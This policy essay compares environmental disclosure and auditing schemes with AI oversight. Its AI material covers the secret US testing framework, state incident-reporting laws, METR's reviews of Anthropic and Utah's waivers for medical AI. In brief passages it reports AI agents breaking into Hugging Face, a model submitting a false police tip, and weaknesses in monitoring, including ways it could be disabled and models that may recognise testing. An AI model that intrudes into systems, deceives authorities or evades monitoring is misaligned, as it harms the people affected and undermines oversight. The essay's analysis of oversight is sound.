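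A resident could therefore compare the site's emissions with every cap, and check its water use and recycling, without asking an official for a file. The reports also disclosed that emissions of hazardous pollutants per unit of production rose from 70 per cent of their 1997 level in 1998 to 84 per cent in 1999. This was not a breach, because Intel had promised only to stay at or below the 1997 level, but a resident could have raised the increase at the next meeting.

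The resident could not have found out which chemical was responsible. Intel had to give a separate figure only for a hazardous pollutant whose emissions passed 1,000 pounds in a year, and none did in 1998 or 1999. For the eight chemicals below that threshold, it published names and combined totals. A plant could emit 900 pounds of a mild solvent and 100 pounds of a much more poisonous one in one year, then 200 and 800 pounds the next, and its reports would look identical, with the same two names and the same 1,000-pound total. Arizona's health guidelines reduced the danger, but residents had to trust Intel's modelling and its confidential test data.

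EPA liked the format enough to recommend a similar one to every later XL project. Nobody has shown that publishing made Intel's site cleaner, because nobody compared the site with a similar factory that published less.

### Does disclosure change behaviour?

Better evidence comes from the Toxics Release Inventory, the register in which American factories report their releases of listed chemicals each year. Congress created it in 1986, and EPA first published company figures in June 1989.

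James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) tested whether those figures gave investors new information. Hamilton compared the change in each company's share price on the day of the release with the change predicted from the wider market. Companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in value that day. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. The figures were therefore news, but the fall in share prices does not show that companies polluted less.

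Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most on the news later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries. We would expect this if embarrassment in the stock market pushes managers to act, but it isn't conclusive. A company with an unusually bad first year would probably report a better one later anyway. There was also no earlier register to show whether emissions were already falling, and no comparison group of similar large factories that did not have to report.

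Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead had a better comparison in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008). Since the late 1990s, federal law has required American water suppliers to report every year on the contaminants in their water and any rules they have broken. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers must mail them the report, while smaller ones can use cheaper methods such as a newspaper notice. Bennear and Olmstead followed 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 and estimated that, among those required to mail reports, the policy cut total violations by 30 to 44 per cent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

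Large suppliers may also have improved for other reasons, such as easier access to money for new equipment. Still, the fall is big, and it came in an industry whose customers can rarely switch to a competitor, so complaints and local politics may have been enough to cause it. The result also suggests that how a report reaches people matters. AI companies usually post documents on a website, which is closer to the newspaper notice than to mailing people a letter.

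### Better figures without less pollution

All these studies rely on figures that the companies or suppliers produced themselves, so some of the improvement may exist only on paper.

Factories can often estimate their releases rather than measure them, and a new estimation method can lower the reported total even if actual releases stay the same. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the register with readings from EPA's air monitors in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) and found that large drops in reported emissions were not always matched by drops in the monitor readings.

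Reporting thresholds can also make releases appear to fall more than they have. A factory that uses a listed chemical to clean parts, for example, has to report only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. If it cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, it can stop reporting, and its releases seem to drop to zero although they have barely changed. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Bennear calculated that this effect could account for up to 40 per cent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

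Water suppliers could avoid violations by taking extra samples. Under the rule on coliform bacteria, a supplier that took at least 40 samples a month was in violation if more than 5 per cent tested positive. Three positives out of 40 is 7.5 per cent, but 20 more clean samples would lower the rate to exactly 5 per cent, and the supplier would comply without making the water any safer. Bennear, Katrina Jessoe and Olmstead found in *Sampling Out* (2009) that Massachusetts suppliers did take extra samples strategically, and that many more violations would have been detected if they had taken only the required number.

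This doesn't invalidate the results on mailed reports, which covered many kinds of violation, but it does mean that a disclosure rule needs a fixed method of counting. An AI developer that reports incidents per million tests could improve its record in the same way, by running more easy tests.

### A testing framework that the public can't read

The federal AI testing framework gives outsiders no published measures to track. Officials finished it at the end of July 2026. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official, when asked for details, did not immediately say which measures the government would use or how it would report results. The White House then decided not to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

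Some companies had far more access than the public. Officials shared a draft with industry, and companies sent back edits. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when the White House presented the final version in early August, it did not let attendees scan or photograph it, so even the companies it briefed are partly working from memory. They left unsure who would review their models and which models counted. One person described the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". Nolan adds that officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, which would leave little time to fix a deep problem.

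The non-profit Protect Democracy asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without any oversight. That claim goes beyond what is known, since the scheme is officially voluntary, but outsiders can't tell how voluntary it is in practice without seeing the text.

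The government first responded with 132 pages that were almost entirely blanked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government refused that too, withholding all 30 records it had found, or 60 pages, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons by early November.

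The lawsuit forced the government to list the records it was withholding. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release, and the earliest is dated 25 June. Officials were therefore clearing customers for early access more than a month before they finished the framework.

### How much of the secrecy does security justify?

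The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports two defences of the secrecy: national security and the fact that the document is still changing. The second is weak, because EPA revised its procedure for Project XL twice in public, and companies could always read the current version.

The security argument is strong for some parts of the scheme. If a developer knows the test questions, it can train a model to do well on them or to hide its abilities. An enemy could learn which attacks the government fears most. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted in the same article that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Similarly, the June executive order provides for a classified benchmarking process but neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework.

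| Part of the scheme | Does security justify secrecy? |
|---|---|
| Test questions and the scores that trigger concern | Yes |
| Flaws that the developer has not yet fixed | Yes, until it fixes them |
| Names of trusted partners | Partly. A list could show thieves where to find a model, but officials could publish how they choose |
| Which kinds of model the scheme covers | Only where the definition would reveal a test score |
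| Who reviews a model, for how long, and how a company applies | No |
| Legal authority for the scheme | No |

The government hardly disagrees on the last point. The record it cited on legal authority was a draft executive order, which it withheld as privileged internal advice, not on national-security grounds. It did claim that releasing the framework itself would cause grave damage to national security, although The Next Web had reported in August that only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. Officials may have classified the document later, or the report may have been wrong. Seven pages could also mix sensitive and harmless material, but the government maintained that it could not separate a releasable passage from any of the 30 records.

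Secrecy can also weaken security. The scheme works only if developers volunteer, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports worries that companies that weren't briefed will not join because they know too little about it. A dangerous model from one of those companies would then reach the public without the scheme's review.

In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that it had told the federal testing centre to stop publishing its findings. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) points out that the centre's published work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid models with serious security flaws. Budd wanted the centre to keep publishing "to the extent possible". This is a sensible standard, because customers can use a finding that a model is easy to hijack even if the testers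 leave out how to do it.

### What California and New York make developers publish

State law now requires more openness than any federal agreement. California's S.B. 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's legislature amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's text closely, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws impose their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

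| | California, S.B. 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | The developer publishes its safety framework | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| What the public learns about incidents | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | Yearly reports from a new state office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

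California's law also requires developers to publish some results and reasons. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it has to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outsiders took part. If it makes an important change to its framework, it has to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must generally describe the kind of information it removed and why. The White House could have redacted its own seven pages in the same way, with a description of what it removed and why.

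California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, which turns a company's description of its practices into something like an enforceable promise. But the developer writes the promise, so it can avoid breaking it by promising little, as German industry did on climate. The frameworks also differ from company to company. Investors could rank factories using the Toxics Release Inventory because every factory reported pounds of the same chemicals, but neither state law creates an equivalent for AI.

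The weakest part is the narrow definition of an incident. In California, a theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Axios reports that the state laws do not cover the break-in, and that the federal framework includes no process for reporting such incidents publicly. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but to regulators rather than to the public.

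### The false tip in Philadelphia

A smaller incident shows how these rules would apply to an ordinary failure. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Anthropic included the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

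The tip did no known harm, but a more convincing one could have wasted detectives' time or brought suspicion on an innocent person. The police were best placed to limit the damage if they had known.

California's law would probably not have required Anthropic to report the false tip. Nobody died or was hurt, the model deceived the police rather than Anthropic, and a false tip has little to do with catastrophe. The law may not cover the model either, since Haiku is Anthropic's smallest and could fall below the computing threshold. New York's shorter deadline would make no difference to an incident outside the definition. The public knows about the tip because Anthropic chose to publish it, which is to the company's credit but gives no assurance that a less willing developer would do the same.

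Even a broader definition would not have fixed the delay, because California's 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident. A company that monitors its models poorly therefore has fewer incidents to report and can report them later. A reporting rule would need to be paired with a monitoring rule, such as a duty to review, within a few days, what a model has sent to outside websites.

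Environmental law has a better trigger for reporting. An American plant that spills more than a set quantity of a hazardous chemical must notify the authorities immediately, whether or not anyone has been hurt. An AI law could list acts that a developer must report whatever the outcome, such as entering another organisation's computers or sending false information to a public authority. It could also require the developer to tell the victim first.

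## Which outside checks caught false or weak compliance?

Outside checks caught the most false reporting when the company could not choose or pay its checker and someone else repeated part of the checker's work. An experiment in Gujarat, India, combined these features and cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. Reviews of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, have produced serious criticism, but Anthropic agreed to the terms of those reviews and could have refused them.

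### The auditor's conflict of interest

A company that hires its own auditor can also replace it, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing the client. A reputation for leniency attracts more clients. Strict auditors therefore win fewer contracts, and over time lenient ones do more of the audits, even if nobody offers a bribe.

The same pressure makes audits cheap. If the company and the auditor both know what the report will say, the auditor can skip the measurements and charge less.

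Max Bazerman and two colleagues argued in 1997 that close involvement in a client's interests, more than money, makes it psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial. If that is right, changing who pays them won't help much.

### How Gujarat's audits failed

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories that were likely to pollute heavily to submit an outside audit every year. Auditors had to visit three times, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send the results to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years running, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

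*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that everyone involved distrusted the audit results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so an honest auditor would have lost about 16,000 on the job. The board barely looked at the reports, and industry went to court to end the scheme on the ground that the board did nothing with them.

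### The experiment

The researchers and the board took all 473 plants that had to submit these audits in two regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report said.
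- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. Half of these visits came within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

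Auditors knew that colleges would recheck 20 per cent of their visits. An auditor who made up readings on five visits would have had about a two-in-three chance of having at least one of them rechecked.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

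The old system was as bad as people had said. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit on particles from their boilers, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new system |
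|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings really within the limit about six months after the last audits | 57% | 60% (difference not statistically significant) |

Some false reporting survived, since auditors under the new system still reported far too many plants as just below the limit. But the improvement came from the new system rather than from better auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported breaches more often at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. This is good evidence against Bazerman's pessimism, at least where the auditor is measuring something.

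### Did the factories get cleaner?

Pollution at plants under the new system fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants outside the new system contributed to that estimate, which dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

The improvement was almost entirely in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Pollution can fall a lot and still exceed the limit. For example, at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, organic pollution that uses up oxygen averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. If it fell in line with the average for water pollutants, it dropped by about 60 milligrams per litre, which would have left the average plant at more than four times the limit.

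The dirtiest plants responded most because the board punished them most. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in over 70 per cent when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit and did not clean up. Better auditing reduced pollution where the board was prepared to act on the results.

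Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost around $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of $7,300, but warned that these figures were far from definitive.

### Which part of the reform worked?

Nobody can say how much random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat readings each contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four at once.

The bonus for accuracy started a year later. Reported pollution at these plants jumped when it did, while the figures at the other plants stayed flat. The bonus therefore probably had its own effect, although the researchers had not assigned it at random. The evidence that the repeat readings improved accuracy is weaker. Auditors working under the old system reported more accurately when a college had recently rechecked one of their clients, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

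The changes probably also depended on each other, so a government that copied only the cheapest part of the reform couldn't expect the same result. If auditors had been paid more but not rechecked, they could have kept the extra money without auditing more accurately. With rechecking alone, a plant could still have looked for a more lenient auditor the next year.

The experiment also had unusually strong official backing. 3ie, which helped to fund the research, reports in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the board approved the changes and had people on the study team. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers point out that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

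### Responsible Care, with and without certificates

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to follow codes on safety, waste and emissions, but for years no outsider verified that they did, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

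In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members had improved more slowly than chemical companies outside the programme. They attributed this to the lack of sanctions, which let a company with a poor record join, share in the programme's good name and carry on as before. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members. After weighting each chemical by its toxicity, they found that membership had increased pollution.

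From 2005 the association required members to get a certificate from an outside auditor. Both studies end before then, so they show only how the code performed without this check. The certificates may have limited value, partly because the company picks and pays the certifier, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors. The certifier also examines the company's management system, which is its procedures for setting goals, training staff and correcting mistakes. A plant's emissions can rise even when these procedures are excellent. A lenient certifier is also harder to catch than a lenient auditor in Gujarat, because there is no measurement for an inspector to repeat a week later.

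### Why some inspectors find more

Even auditors working for the same firm differ in how much they report. In a 2016 study, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill examined thousands of private audits, mostly of working conditions, at factories that supply international brands. Audit teams recorded fewer violations when a member had been to the factory before, and when the factory rather than its customer paid for the audit. Teams with more training and experience recorded more, as did teams that included women.

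Nobody counted the actual violations, so a longer list might partly reflect a stricter audit team. Still, there is no obvious reason why a factory would have fewer violations because it paid for its own audit.

The result on repeat visits is hard to apply to AI, because an auditor may need months to understand how a company trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's business is expensive. A fixed term of perhaps three years, which the company could not shorten or renew, would be a reasonable compromise.

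Based on these studies, a buyer, regulator or journalist can ask of any AI audit who chose the auditor, who paid, what the auditor could see, who rechecked the work and who could read the result. The White House accord does not mention rechecking.

### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument in eight claims. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the skill to do serious harm unnoticed). It also thinks it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from lesser kinds.

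Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes material the company left out of the public one. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

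Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will not hold for long, because each new model is more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

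Anthropic told the public that its monitoring did not cover all the work its AI agents did and that there were simple ways to disable it, but it described those ways only in the internal version of its report. It wanted to keep them out of search engines and training data, which is a fair reason, because a model that had read the list could use it. However, examples that the public could not see led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the published report would have been too reassured.

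This check caught a weak argument, but it would have had more trouble catching a false one, because the METR reviewers relied on Anthropic's own account. The colleges in Gujarat, by contrast, went to the factory and took their own samples. If Anthropic had left a bad test result out of both versions, the reviewers would have had little chance of noticing.

### What METR found when it saw more

METR has had better access at other times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let staff give interviews. In February and March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. This is the nearest thing in AI to a repeat reading in Gujarat, because the researcher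 tested the control instead of reading a description of it. Anthropic is the best-documented case, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment in the same months that also included Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Some of these reviews changed what Anthropic wrote. In March METR (2026) criticised the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its work, mainly because test results may be less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested. In May METR (2026) found that another report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems automating AI research. Anthropic prepared revisions both times. Better-argued reports help the next reviewer find weaknesses in the argument, though they don't make the models safer.

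On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff got desks and computers at Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The October review did not benefit from this access because work on it had started under the older terms.

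The first results came on 5 November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators saw the private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report, which shows that a company can still change the standard an auditor checks it against.

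The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that deeper access came with tighter limits on what METR could publish. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

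That right is important because without it, readers would have assumed that the published evidence was all there was. They still have to take the conclusions largely on trust, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator could review the same material and publish only whether it agreed, which would help readers judge the conclusions without revealing the evidence to competitors.

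### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. Accenture is less clearly independent, because it set up a business group in late 2025 to help its clients adopt Anthropic's models. It is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it benefits if customers trust Claude.

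SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR fails the test as well, for three reasons: METR is too close to Anthropic, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. As evidence of the closeness, Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says METR would probably have to stand aside under the rules for accountants.

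The published reviews seem independent. METR told the company hosting its review that a report was inadequate, that the company's monitoring looked weak and that the company may have passed its own warning line. But readers can't see any criticisms that friendly reviewers chose to leave out, and the record of Gujarat's audit firms suggests that it is unwise to rely on an auditor's character when the terms of the job could keep the auditor honest.

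Gyges's point about authority is the strongest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can't remove those supervisors, and they answer to an agency that can punish it, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement.

| | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker sees | Who rechecks | Who sees the result |
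|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant, on agreed dates | Almost nobody | The regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central pool | The same | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | The regulator |
| White House accord | The company | The company | Not specified | Nobody | A committee of the company's board |
| METR's October 2026 review | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Mostly METR's donors | One internal report | Nobody | The public, unless Anthropic objects |
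| METR's November 2026 work | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Mostly METR's donors | Extensive internal data | Nobody | The public, without most of the key evidence |

The AI arrangements have improved most on access, and METR's funding lets it avoid the worst of the conflict of interest that fees create. However, none of the arrangements has anyone to repeat the checks.

### Proposals for AI auditing

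*Frontier AI Auditing*, a detailed plan that Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes that auditors use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. Each audit would be labeled with one of four "assurance levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The plan would start all frontier developers at the lowest level and move the most advanced ones to the next fairly soon.

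The labels would show customers how deep an audit went. Without them, customers couldn't tell whether the accord's "auditor" was someone who read a single report or a team that spent a year inside the company. But a company could still choose a lenient firm to carry out the audit.

Some state lawmakers have looked to private bodies, which supporters call independent verification organisations, to do the checking. California's S.B. 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve such bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over harm their models caused. That certificate would be worth more than anything a factory in Gujarat could get from its auditor, so developers would have a strong reason to take part and an equally strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. If several bodies compete for developers' fees,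 the easiest one is likely to attract the most business. The attorney general could prevent this by assigning developers to bodies and paying for a random sample of repeat checks, neither of which would need much money by the industry's standards.

The Illinois bill would at least make third-party evaluation compulsory, so a developer there could not respond to a bad report by giving up audits.

### Are there enough auditors?

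All these plans need people who can do the work, and there are not many. They have to understand how companies train models and how tests can mislead, and most people with that knowledge work for a developer or could earn more at one. METR has put six people into a single company, and all six signatories of the accord are due to hire an auditor by the end of December. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. (Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.)

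A shortage of qualified evaluators can become an excuse for skipping outside checks. The EU's code of practice normally calls for developers of the most capable models to bring in independent outside evaluators, but it exempts developers who search properly and can't find a qualified one.

In Gujarat, once the fee covered the cost of an honest audit, more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed. AI companies can afford such fees, and steady demand for audits would give people a reason to train as auditors. Finding enough of them would take longer than it did in Gujarat, where sampling wastewater was already a standard skill.

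An ordinary security auditor can check much of what a company promises, including whether a monitor is switched on, what share of the agents' work it covers, how many alerts staff read each week and how long they take to respond. The few experts who can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities could then spend their time on that question. Government testers could repeat a random sample of the auditors' and experts' checks. CAISI already has access to several companies' models, but its budget would keep the sample small.

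## What happens when a state waives rules for one AI product?

Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements are the closest current parallel to Project XL. Since December 2024 the state has relaxed its rules for at least seven AI products, most of them in health care. The scheme has its own statute, which XL lacked, and each agreement ends after a year unless the state extends it. But a company doesn't have to show that its product will protect people better than the rule did. Early results from the best-known pilot showed no serious harm and no measured benefit.

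### What the statute allows

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, inside the state's Department of Commerce. Anyone who uses AI in Utah, or wants to, can apply to the office for an agreement. An agreement can set a rule aside, cap the fines for breaking it, or give the company a "cure period", which is time to fix a breach before the state imposes a penalty. Every law the agreement doesn't mention still applies. The office and the agency that enforces the rule both have to sign. For medical products, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.

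The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes how a company seeks a waiver for a health product. The company submits a short proposal, then a long one of 20 to 50 pages or more. Outside reviewers with clinical and technical experience assess the long proposal. The office then tries out the product, looks for ways to make it fail, and negotiates the terms of the waiver.

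The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (H.B. 320, 2026) changed the scheme, effective 6 May 2026. FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* reproduces part of the earlier text.

| | 2024 law | Since H.B. 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs with the office | Relevant agencies | The heads of those agencies |
| Limits on the number of users and the area | Every agreement had to include them | An agreement "may include" them |
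| Audits by the office | No express duty | Regular audits required |
| Reporting and disclosures to consumers | Not among the required terms | Required terms |
| Repaying users | Listed among the terms an agreement could set | No longer listed |
| Benchmarks | The office had to work with companies to set them | Duty repealed |
| Longest possible term | Two years | Three years |

The new signature rule makes a named official answerable for each waiver, and the audit duty is a clear improvement. Loosening the limits on users matters because those limits cap the damage if a product turns out to be dangerous. The office can still impose them, but a company can now argue that the law doesn't require them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox* still tells the public that every agreement must specify how many people can use a product, who they are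 and where.

H.B. 320 also created the "joint interpretation agreement", in which the state and a company agree on how an existing rule applies to AI without waiving it. Intel's XL permit worked similarly. A lenient interpretation of a rule can benefit a company as much as a waiver, so these agreements need the same scrutiny.

### From a school chatbot to acne treatment

ElizaChat, which makes a mental wellness app for teenage students, signed the first agreement on 2 December 2024. An app that offers encouragement can drift into conversations that only a licensed therapist may have. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* explains that if this happens inadvertently, the company has 30 days to fix the problem. In return, the company must have a protocol for passing severe cases to trusted adults, and it promised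 to meet data privacy standards. It can introduce the app in phases in participating school districts, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat*.

This concession is modest because the licensing rule stays in place and the company only gets time to correct a mistake. The office's director, Zach Boyd, said ElizaChat was sharing data with the state and that this had been educational, according to Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director*. He gave no figures on how the students were doing.

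The second company, Dentacor, signed in 2025. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes Dentacor's product as an AI-assisted tool that helps make dental diagnoses from X-rays.

The later agreements go further, because they let AI take part in decisions about treatment.

| Company | What the AI may do | Main safeguard | What the company owes the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (signed October 2025) | Renew about 190 common medicines | A doctor approves every renewal in the first phase | Monthly reports on approvals, refusals, agreement with doctors, complaints and harm |
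| Legion Health (April 2026) | Renew some psychiatric medicines | The same, with numerical pass marks | Much the same |
| August AI (October 2026) | Renew existing prescriptions | A doctor approves every renewal in the first phase | Monthly reports |
| Nolla Health (October 2026) | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and gels | Two independent doctors approve every prescription in the first stage | Monthly safety summaries; serious events within 24 hours |
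| Expect Fitness (October 2026) | Assess patients and deliver pelvic floor exercises | Limits on the treatments it may offer | Monthly safety summaries; serious events within 24 hours |

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the October pilots were added to the scheme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) notes that these pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without a human reviewing each one first.

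### What Doctronic received and promised

Doctronic runs an AI health assistant. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) still has "draft" in its heading, but the parties signed it in October 2025. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves who they are and photographs the medicine's label or bottle.
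2. The system checks Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests.
4. It approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor.

The AI can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. For the first 250 patients, a doctor had to check each decision before the prescription reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor would check afterwards. After that, doctors would review a sample of 5 to 10 per cent each month.

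In exchange, the licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises a renewal. It also excused the system from some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

Each renewal is issued under a licensed doctor's name. The division also agreed not to pursue that doctor for unprofessional conduct if he or she relied on the AI, acted only as the named prescriber, and had no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the licensing standards for the professionals responsible "are untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic text. Patients can still sue for malpractice, but the division gave up some of its power to discipline the named prescriber.

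The agreement also set no score that Doctronic had to reach in the review phases, though it listed what the company would measure, such as how often doctors agreed with the AI. The proposal's evidence on accuracy came from a study that Doctronic's chief executive had co-written. In that study of urgent-care visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2 per cent of cases, but urgent care is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a medicine for years.

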